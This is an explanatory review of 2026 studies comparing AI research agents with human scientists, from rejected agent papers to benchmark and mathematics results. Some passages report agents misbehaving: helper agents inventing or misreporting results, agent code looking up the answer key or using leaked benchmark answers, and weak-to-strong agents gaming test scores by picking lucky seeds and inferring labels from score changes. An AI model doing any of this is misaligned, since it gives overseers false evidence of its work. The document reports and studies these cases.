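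Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, rented graphics processors, its own Linux machine and web access. It could send drafts for review to another copy of the model and to three outside AI reviewing tools. Kirgis and colleagues granted 24 hours of the six days as an extension, after both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewers rated "Weak Reject". The researchers also repaired a fault in the harness and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no advice specific to either question.

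The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 ("Reject") | 1 of 6 ("Strong Reject") |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen objected that the TabPFN agent had tested a few signals inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow. NeurIPS would also have rejected the papers without review, because both ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine.

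The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault themselves. Before the runs, nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered a question about failures had expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented its results. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times across the runs, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft.

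### How the runs went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures from the logs: poor judgement of what a publishable paper requires, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, reluctance to abandon a failing approach, poor use of time and money, and drift from instructions.

Several of these occurred together in the TabPFN run. The agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, relying on small experiments and artificial changes to the data. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of resuming the search, it wrote a negative-result paper arguing that no such alarm could exist. The assignment required a paper and gave no option to report failure, which may have encouraged this. A human researcher with that much time left might still have started again.

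In the personas run, the agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. It stopped after five hours because the first method had produced some basic positive results, and it ignored the other two. It later tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim.

The agents received useful criticism but responded poorly to it. The personas agent's own reviewer complained that the traits were "hand-picked", and Africa later made the same complaint. But the AI reviews listed serious objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a better experiment. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance. They might have rejected any paper, so this doesn't show that they can recognise good research.

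Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. They also did not follow explicit rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. Each had one paid credit for the strongest outside reviewing tool, but only one used it.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake with money when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the TabPFN question in Codex. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing and almost 100 hours unused. It found a real data set that had changed naturally, an improvement on the artificial changes in the first run. But its experiments were still too small, and it made no new contribution.

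### Few graders, and none of them blind

The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They were also coauthors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues concede that this isn't ideal, but reply that the papers were "unambiguously of poor quality". They have released materials from the runs so that other experts can judge for themselves, although they withheld one agent's paper and detailed logs because the original human paper wasn't yet public.

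The reply is fairly convincing for these two papers. A paper that is too long breaks the rules no matter who reads it, and the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. Both graders also thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, so they were evidently willing to give an agent credit.

The small sample is a more serious weakness. Before the runs, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. An agent with a 30% chance on each paper would fail on both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so two rejections are weak evidence against that estimate. The study also graded no human attempts at the same questions. Leading conferences reject most human submissions too, so a rejection alone doesn't show that an agent is worse than a typical researcher. The very low scores and the graders'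 confidence are stronger evidence of that.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for thinking that AI systems improving themselves are unlikely to lead soon to runaway superintelligence. They want to include "adversarial collaborators", who disagree with this view, in future evaluations. A reader of the article objects in a comment that keeping to a budget and deciding when work is finished may depend on the harness as much as on the model. The repeat in Codex partly addresses this objection, though the team spent less effort tuning that harness.

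*Real science is harder than benchmarks* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in the natural sciences. As Kirgis and colleagues describe it, specialised agent systems wrote full papers, and domain experts compared them with published ones. The experts had not written the published papers, so they had less reason to favour the original approach. But those papers were already public, so an agent could have seen the answers.

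### 936 studies from 35 laboratories

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), the study of 936 agents, compared far more papers but used models instead of people for the blind grading. Maier (2026) gives the most detailed account in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

For twelve weeks, from August to November 2026, agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace on the research platform alphaXiv. The project grew from one laboratory to five, then to 35. People chose the broad topics, hardware and budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses and carried out the studies. People were not supposed to write code or edit papers. However, the laboratories themselves reported how far they had intervened, and nobody fully verified their reports, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026).

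The agents wrote 936 studies with code and data. Most studies trained or examined small language models, so other agents could check the results on a computer. Only 22.6% of the studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected themselves before publication, 32 times in total.

Ahmad and colleagues matched 202 of these studies with 202 human preprints from the same months. They removed the author information and had two Gemini models rate the full texts. The mean scores appear in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026).

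| Mean score out of 10 | Agents' studies | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' lead on the first two measures was about five times as large as the human lead on novelty. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison therefore shows only that one laboratory's procedure produced papers that model judges rated highly.

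### What judges miss when they read only the text

The ratings for rigour are difficult to trust because the judges saw the papers but not the code. Other tests in the same project show how much judges can miss without the code. Ahmad and colleagues gave 21 configurations of text-only model judges a simple check that used text with scrambled words, and all 21 failed.

In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and referees. Its referees wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. In one test, referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. They raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the corrections disclosed the limitation.

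Reading the code was much more effective. When the referees stopped during an outage, the agent serving as editor examined the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program checked answers by looking them up in the answer key. Another study gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, a different agent checked its submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

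A guest editor later turned 276 referee criticisms into programs and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. So the referees often found real problems, but about half of their major criticisms did not overturn the conclusion, and the editor could tell which ones only by running the programs.

The agents' high score for matching claims to evidence also conflicts with an analysis of their abstracts. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect, although an experiment that is too small can miss a real one. The two samples of papers differ, but the conflict suggests that the Gemini judges rewarded cautious wording without checking whether the conclusion followed. The judges did not run the code behind the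 human preprints either, so those papers could contain similar faults.

### New concepts in one research area

Ahmad and colleagues also compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers accepted at major conferences in 2025 and 2026. All were on continual learning, the agents' largest research topic, which studies how a model can learn new material without losing what it learned before. The figures of 20% and about 90% for papers with a new method, concept or problem setting come from this comparison, so they cover only continual learning, not all 936 studies.

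The human papers also offered more solutions, with 76% proposing a fix that outperformed the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Most agents diagnosed a problem in a small test environment they had built and stopped there. When both sides asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use.

The novelty gap is much larger here than in the comparison with preprints, partly because conference reviewers had selected the human papers, while the agents' studies went through no such selection. A paper that only diagnoses a problem is probably harder to get accepted, so human studies of that kind may be missing from the 166.

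A rough calculation shows how much selection could matter. Of the agents' 125 studies, 20%, or 25, had something new. If a conference accepted a quarter of the 125, or 31, and all 25 were among them, the share with something new would rise to 81%. This assumes that reviewers select almost entirely for new concepts, which is unrealistic. If they had no such preference, the share would stay at 20%. The true gap between comparable papers is probably somewhere between what the 0.4 points in the first comparison and the 70 percentage points in the second suggest, though the two scales can't be converted into each other.

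Text-only ratings may also understate the difference. A judge can give 7 out of 10 for novelty to a paper that presents a small variation well, whereas counting insights means deciding whether the paper introduces anything new at all. Times Higher Education quotes Ahmad and colleagues as finding that agents without human direction "clustered around small open-weight models and incremental benchmark variants".

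### ScientistTwo and its 86 improvements

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, reach a far more favourable conclusion. Their system, from Google Cloud AI Research and the University of Waterloo, tackled 107 problems taken from papers at leading conferences. They report that it improved on 86 of them and writes "expert-level, publishable papers" without human intervention. It works as follows:

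1. It starts from the best human method for a problem and lists that method's limitations.
2. It generates ideas for overcoming them, ranks the ideas by a novelty score from a model, and tests the highest-ranked ones on part of the benchmark data.
3. It runs the successful ideas on the full benchmark, revises them in the light of the results and selects the best.
4. It carries out an ablation study, which removes parts of the new method to see how much each one contributes.
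5. It drafts a paper and sends it to a model reviewer. It then runs further experiments to answer the criticism, and repeats the process until another model considers the paper good enough for the conference.

Each of the 86 successes is a problem on which the new method scored better than the published one, rather than an accepted paper. The average relative improvement was 25.2%, about the same as reducing an error rate from 4% to 3%.

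Some of this improvement may come from selection, because the system tries many ideas and keeps the one with the best results. If 20 ideas are all exactly as good as the published method, and chance alone decides whether each scores above or below it, at least one will almost certainly score above it. To rule this out, the final scores must come from data that wasn't used to choose the idea. Chance is unlikely to explain a large gain on a stable benchmark, but an average gain of 25.2% could include many small gains and a few very large ones.

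The claim about publishable papers rests on model reviewers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored the system's papers higher on average than accepted human papers from ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. Kirgis and colleagues had given their agents this reviewer, among other tools, and found it the most lenient of them. It recommended acceptance for early drafts of the papers that the human experts rejected, and the agents then cited this approval in their final reports.

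The comparison with human papers is also uneven. ScientistTwo revises each paper until a model reviewer approves it, while human researchers write for human reviewers. Even if a different model gives the final score, it may reward the same features as the first, since Kim and colleagues found that model reviewers' objections overlap much more than human reviewers' do. ScientistTwo also stops when it finds no improvement, so its hardest problems may not produce papers, which could raise its average score.

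Model scores are weak evidence that human reviewers would like the papers. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) found that automated reviewer scores did not predict human ones, though it used much older models. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, AI reviewers judged five agent papers favourable or borderline for a workshop, but the paper states that nobody had calibrated those judgements against human decisions.

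### Why the studies disagree

In the evaluations by Kirgis, Ahmad and Nam and their colleagues, the agents started from different material and had to meet different standards.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Ahmad and colleagues | Nam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A question from an unpublished paper | A broad topic | A published problem with a method to beat |
| Main judge | The paper's authors | Two Gemini models; a count of new concepts | Benchmark scores; model reviewers |
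| Main result | Both papers rejected | Higher for rigour, lower for novelty | 86 of 107 methods improved |

ScientistTwo starts from a source paper, after people have done much of the research. They have found a problem worth solving, shown that progress is possible, and chosen data and a measure of success, so the system can tell after every experiment whether its results have improved. In the personas task, by contrast, the agent had to decide which traits to study, how to measure them and what would count as an answer, and these were the choices Africa criticised.

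The published starting point also makes contamination possible. Other researchers may have improved on the method since then, and an agent could combine their ideas without discovering anything. The shadow evaluations protected against this by using unpublished papers.

The results disagree much less when they concern the same kind of achievement. Beating a published score takes competent engineering and many trials, and Kirgis and colleagues also found the engineering competent. The authors in that study rejected the papers for weak evidence and for adding little to existing work, and benchmark scores measure neither. A new method can beat a published one by a quarter and still be a minor variation on it, like much of the work in Ahmad and colleagues' study.

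Differences in who graded the papers may explain the rest. No human expert scored ScientistTwo's papers in the evaluations that Nam and colleagues cite as evidence of the papers' quality, whereas Africa and Nguyen rejected two papers that they would have rejected whatever the benchmark scores. A blind review by people of ScientistTwo's papers alongside human papers on the same problems would show whether its success extends beyond the benchmarks.

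## Who the human scientists are and what each side is given

A judge who reads only the text of a paper can't tell whether it took three years in a laboratory or a night of computing. The result of a comparison therefore also depends on who did the human work and on how much time, money and prior knowledge each side had.

### Five kinds of human baseline

The most direct baseline comes from people who attempt the agent's task under the same limits on time and tools. Scientists don't normally work this way, because the problem is new to them, they usually work alone, and they have to stop after some hours or days. Short limits tend to favour the agent, which starts running code within minutes. Evaluators can favour the humans by keeping only the best human attempt.

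Competition entrants also work under the same limits, but their skill and effort vary widely. An agent that beats the average entrant may have beaten people who gave up early, while the winner of a large competition is partly lucky.

In shadow evaluations, the baseline is the scientists who wrote a paper, and they had months to work on the question. Their project also succeeded well enough to become a paper, whereas failed projects often go unreported. Both facts favour the human side. Using a whole field's published record as the baseline favours it even more, because the record collects the successes of many groups over many years.

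The fifth kind is an estimate of how long the work would take a human, as with Kosmos's "six months". No human actually does the work. Estimates often favour the agent, because they may count every step it took and often come from people who built it or worked with it.

The choice of people also matters within each kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) timed people on 170 tasks to work out how long a task an agent can complete. The answer could differ by a large factor depending on the subject and whose times were used. For example, a repair that takes a newcomer a day may take the program's own developer an hour.

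### EurekaBench: a field's progress against four hours

In EurekaBench, Geng and colleagues use human scientists' current published progress on each problem as the human solution. The agent gets one H100, a graphics processor for AI work, and at most 1,000 iterations and four hours. The listed costs are $23.96 for Claude Fable 5.1 and $24.62 for GPT-6 Astra, presumably per run. For the ice shelf problem, this means comparing at most four hours of agent work with a full research project.

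The insight questions also come partly from the same human work, and the rest come from open questions in the source studies and from insights the experts thought possible. The human solutions do not support about 30% of the questions. Still, a list that starts from one team's conclusions favours that team. Ching-Yao Lai co-wrote both EurekaBench and the ice shelf study. Researchers who worked on a source study know best which questions matter, but they are likely to think first of the insights their own work produced.

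This can create a gap even when both sides find equally many insights. Suppose a problem has 20 worthwhile insights. The scientists find 10 and an agent finds 10, with 5 in common. The evaluators write 12 questions, 8 about insights the scientists found and 4 about insights they missed. The scientists score 8 out of 12, or 67%. The agent found half of each group, so its expected score is about 4 + 2 = 6 out of 12, or 50%, which is 17 percentage points lower. Fable and Astra trailed the human work by more than that, so an effect of this size would explain only part of their gap. The real effect could be smaller or larger, depending on how many questions came from the human work and how much the two sides' findings overlap.

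Other features of the design help the agent. It receives a problem that experts have already judged important, the puzzling observation that started the research, and a working simulator. The scientists had to make that observation themselves and often had to build the tools.

On balance, the baseline probably widens the gap. The scores compare what researchers in a field have understood so far with what an agent can work out in four hours. They don't show how an agent would compare with one scientist given the same amount of time.

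If both sides had equal hours, the agent would probably win without discovering much, because a scientist with four hours might spend most of them learning the simulator. Giving the agent years would not reproduce the human conditions, because agents often stop early. Kirgis and colleagues saw this in their own study, and they also cite the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, another test of AI research, where people had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. They suspect that models learn from human writing how long work takes, and so misjudge how much an agent can do in an hour.

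A more informative test would give both sides several time limits and record how their scores change. Experts who had no part in the source studies could write some of the questions.

### How the time limit changes the ranking

When one side starts fast and the other keeps improving, the evaluators' choice of time limit decides which side wins. The usual example is RE-Bench, a 2024 test from the research organisation METR, in which agents were ahead of human experts at two hours but behind them when both had more time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes the same pattern in tests of AI research with models from 2024 and 2025. Those models are out of date, but the point about time limits still holds.

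The DO Challenge, from the drug-discovery company Deep Origin, shows how much human results depend on who takes part and how much time they have. Contestants search one million "poses", each a molecule in a possible position inside a target protein. Every pose has a hidden score for its promise as a drug. A contestant may look up 100,000 of these scores and submit up to three lists of 3,000 poses. The result is the percentage of the 1,000 best poses that appear on the list. A contestant who looks up 100,000 scores at random should find about 100 of the 1,000 best poses, for a result of about 10%.

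In a 2025 competition, 20 teams with experience in machine learning and software each had ten hours and the same computing resources. The teams could use AI coding assistants, and many did, so many of the human results came from people working with AI.

| Contestant | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best competition team | 10 hours | 16.4% |
| Another team, which continued after the competition | More than 10 hours | 37.2% |
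| First outside expert | 10 hours | 33.6% |
| Deep Thought, the company's agent system (best run) | 10 hours | 33.5% |
| Second outside expert | No limit | 77.8% |

Deep Thought's score was twice that of the best competition team, about the same as one expert's, and less than half that of a different expert who had unlimited time. The gap between the two experts' scores reflects differences in skill as well as time.

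Deep Origin later reported much higher scores for newer models. In six runs, Claude Opus 5 scored between 53.4% and 92.2%, and three of the runs beat the unlimited expert. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted no result in four attempts with the old Deep Thought harness, but scored 68.5% and 74.6% in Codex.

These claims need care because the company designed the task, built Deep Thought and ran the new tests itself. It compared the new runs with human scores from 2025, although people could now use better assistants. The task and example solutions had also been public since April 2025, before any of the new models came out. When Deep Origin showed the models its paper's title and abstract, they recognised the study but couldn't reconstruct the scoring rule. Claude Opus 4.5, which also came out after the task was public, scored only 27.3% to 30.7%. This suggests that public exposure alone didn't produce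 the high scores, but Opus 5 may have learned more from the same material.

### A closer match between experts and models

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) controlled the conditions more tightly. It gave 24 experts and 20 models eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training text for a language model. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 and 120 hours of clock time. The experts and models only designed the experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, ran every experiment without being told whether a person or a model was in charge.

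The experts had research experience in the subject of their task, and first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about it. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which makes this a purer human baseline than the DO Challenge teams. The measure is:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs ÷ computing time the model needs to reach the same score

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This average covers seven of the eight tasks because the model refused one.

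Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's average over six attempts per task with the best human attempt. This favours the humans and makes Opus 5.5's result more impressive. But every task also came with a quick, reliable score to improve. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, this drop is not statistically significant, and the experts Opus 5 was measured against had been able to see their scores.

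The tasks also left little room for original work. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify the submitted solutions by how far they departed from published methods. It found no entirely new component in any of the 540 model submissions it labelled. Of the human submissions, 20% tuned an existing method, 72% combined existing methods and 8% modified one, so none had an entirely new component either. Matched conditions make a comparison fairer, but they may also exclude the research where people have the largest lead.

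### Per hour, per dollar and per project

Both sides had equal computing time, but a human attempt cost about 32 times as much as one by the model. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and a human attempt cost $9,123, including pay at $119 an hour. Jaffe and Sherburn think agents could do much better if they could spend as much as the experts cost.

Many evaluations give agents very little money. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives an agent $10 of model use and 12 hours to try to improve on strong human baselines. A failure under those limits is weak evidence of what the agent could do with a human research budget.

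METR (2026) proposes measuring the performance of agents and people at many levels of spending and finding the point where the two curves cross. Agents make more progress for the money below this "expenditure horizon", and people do above it. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the early results for agents underwhelming but adds that the newest models could change that. Jaffe and Sherburn cite the same work as evidence that agents are approaching the cost-effectiveness of experts on such tasks.

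Another way to compare costs is to fix a score and measure what each side spends to reach it. METR (2026) points out in a separate note that this gives a number only if the agent can reach the score. No agent in EurekaBench reached the human insight score, so this method can't give an agent's cost for that level of insight.

A cheap agent can also do better per dollar but worse overall. In *FIRE-Bench*, where agents rediscover published findings, Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9 at a cost of $2.21, while Claude Code scored 46.7 at a cost of $12.67. Codex scored far more points per dollar, but someone who needed the best answer would still choose Claude Code.

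The two invented reports on the lake with the dying fish show how the choice of unit can determine whether agents or people rank higher. The agent reported 100 findings, of which 3 were worth pursuing, and the biologists reported 10, of which 4 were. Suppose the agent ran for 12 hours and cost $500, while the two biologists each worked 200 hours at $100 an hour. Ten specialists, paid the same rate, then spent four hours checking each finding.

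| Findings worth pursuing | Agent | Biologists | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per project | 3 | 4 | Biologists |
| Per 100 hours, from the start to the last check | 5.8 | 2.0 | Agent |
| Per $10,000, research only | 60 | 1 | Agent |
| Per $10,000, including the checks | 0.74 | 0.91 | Biologists |

The checks cost $40,000 for the agent's report and $4,000 for the biologists'. Even if the agent cost nothing to run, it would still trail the biologists on the last measure, because nearly all of its cost is the specialists' time. The agent would do better if it reported fewer weak findings.

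The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if the cost of running the best agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they can complete, the agents become less competitive with people on price even as they improve.

### What an agent could already know

Prior knowledge is harder to equalise than time or money. Geng and colleagues let agents search the web but block the publications behind each problem and the sites that reproduce them. An agent could still find the conclusion in a news report or later paper that the block missed. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that blocking pages also can't remove what a model learned in training. The ice shelf study, for example, came out in 2025, before any of the seven tested models.

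Unpublished questions give better protection. In the First Proof challenge of February 2026, mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the company's Aletheia system solved six in the week allowed, which was the best result. Jaffe and Sherburn keep TasteVal's tasks secret for the same reason. However, outsiders can't check whether secret tasks are fair, and mathematicians can't reuse a problem as a clean test once its solution is public.

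The safest question for a comparison is one that nobody has answered yet. Google DeepMind describes such a case at Stanford University, where Gary Peltz was looking for existing drugs to treat liver scarring. He picked two candidates, and Co-Scientist, the company's agent for generating hypotheses, picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did. The test results could not have leaked beforehand, although earlier papers may have contained hints. Five drugs is also a very small sample. If two of the five work and the drugs are divided at random, Co-Scientist's three will include both in 3 cases out of 10.

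### Co-Scientist and the superbug hypothesis

The best-known case of an agent matching unpublished work also involves Co-Scientist. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days, it returned five ranked explanations. The top-ranked one was the team's own hypothesis, that some superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species.

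Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said no. The account comes from Google DeepMind, which stands to benefit from the story, though nothing in it suggests that the unpublished result leaked.

An unpublished answer can still be derivable from published work, however. Penadés's laboratory had already published evidence in 2023 that the pieces of DNA involved take tails from viruses. A system with access to that work had an important part of the answer and needed to connect it with the spread between species. Making that connection is still useful, and the team would have liked to have it years earlier. But Penadés also supplied a well-defined question, and defining the question is often a large part of the work.

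Co-Scientist's two days and the team's decade aren't directly comparable, because Co-Scientist only proposed the hypothesis, while the team also spent years trying to prove it. Without the team's experiments, nobody would have known that the first of Co-Scientist's five explanations was right. A single success also can't show how often Co-Scientist's first choice is right.

### Anthropic's enzyme claim

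Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced a discovery that the company's agents made with "only high-level direction" from its scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The agents found a similar pattern of short, repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria, next to the genes for a known enzyme and an unknown protein. Anthropic calls this system ART.

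Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for a closer look. The article says this would take an expert weeks or even months, which is another estimate, not a measured baseline. The agents finished much sooner but, if they all ran throughout, used far more working time, at about 19,950 agent-hours (950 × 21) compared with about 520 hours for three months of one expert's work.

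According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years without publishing their results. They had used Anthropic's models for three of those years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with the models. Mestre is concerned that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts, that its biology team cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

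The two accounts are compatible, since the Copenhagen team may have found the system first and Claude may have found it independently. Mestre has shown how information could have leaked but has given no evidence that it did, and outsiders can't verify Anthropic's denial. They also can't tell how far Anthropic's scientists guided the search, because the company did not describe its exact prompts. Publishing the prompts and the agents' full records would settle how much guidance the scientists gave, but checking for a leak would require access to the training data.

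If Claude did work independently, the case would resemble the superbug one, because an agent would again have reached a result that some specialists already had but hadn't published. The finding is still an observation, because nobody yet knows what the system does.

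## Where agents do better, and how the gap is explained

Outsiders can't tell how much credit Claude deserves for the enzyme system. In other projects, a program scored the results, so the agents' lead is easier to verify. Two of these projects compared agents with people on AI safety research. In mathematics, AI systems have solved problems that had been open for years.

### Agents against the ideas of 28 researchers

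Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), gave agents the task of correcting ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models. One is deception. Another is sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time. Each proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

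share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. This mean drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Twenty-eight human researchers spent up to eight hours devising methods. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and scored it in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average search of 6.4 hours.

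The researchers never saw a score, so they couldn't correct a method that failed. This probably mattered a great deal, because on three of the seven failures no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as support for a division of labour, not as a direct comparison. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would find promising methods, and people would refine them.

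The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. Suppose every method really closes 50% of the gap, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 150 methods would then score about 58%, and the best of six about 54%. But chance can't explain the whole improvement, because the leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

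Anthropic's summary compares the agents' best methods for deception with the average human proposal, which makes the agents' lead look larger than it is. The best methods closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while the proposals of six researchers closed 20% on average. The summary also puts Claude's best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, which would mean that this proposal closed between 62% and 71%.

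Another test compared the agent with a stronger human baseline. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself, and reached an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The agent came close with only about 2,400 training examples, but it was optimising for this audit, whereas a company trains its product for many purposes.

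### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported a larger lead. Their agents had to find out how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can label the training examples. The problem stands in for a future one, in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure is:

gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

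If the teacher scores 60% and a student trained on correct labels scores 80%, a student that reaches 70% with the teacher's labels has recovered 0.5 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The human baseline is weak because two people adapting old methods for a week don't show what a field could do with the problem.

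The agents could also submit any number of answers, so they could use the test scores to guide their search. Some retrained a model with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others changed a single answer and learned the correct label from whether the score rose. On a mathematics data set, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so they didn't need the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks.

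Tests on new data are more informative. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but not on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods in Anthropic's production system, it gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they applied it poorly. The evidence so far supports a strong result on small models, but not a general solution.

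### Open problems from Erdős's list

The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a catalogue of the problems Paul Erdős posed. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered significant and difficult. A model has one attempt, $300 and 72 hours of working time to prove or disprove each one in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

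Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, which brought the total to five. The cost of a solution depends on whether the failures count:

| | Problems solved | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run | 2 | about $20,000 | about $10,000 |
| All attempts | 5 | over $220,000 | over $44,000 |

Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, so nearly all the money went on failed attempts. Success depended largely on the problem. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but needed several tries for each of the other three.

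The set contains only problems that nobody had solved, so the human score at the start was zero. Astra's solutions show that it can solve problems mathematicians had not, but its failures don't show that it is worse than they are. The Lean format also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. After an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in an 18-page proof, the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

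By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, which form 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each family answers about one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. OpenAI said an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, a figure that presumably excludes the failures.

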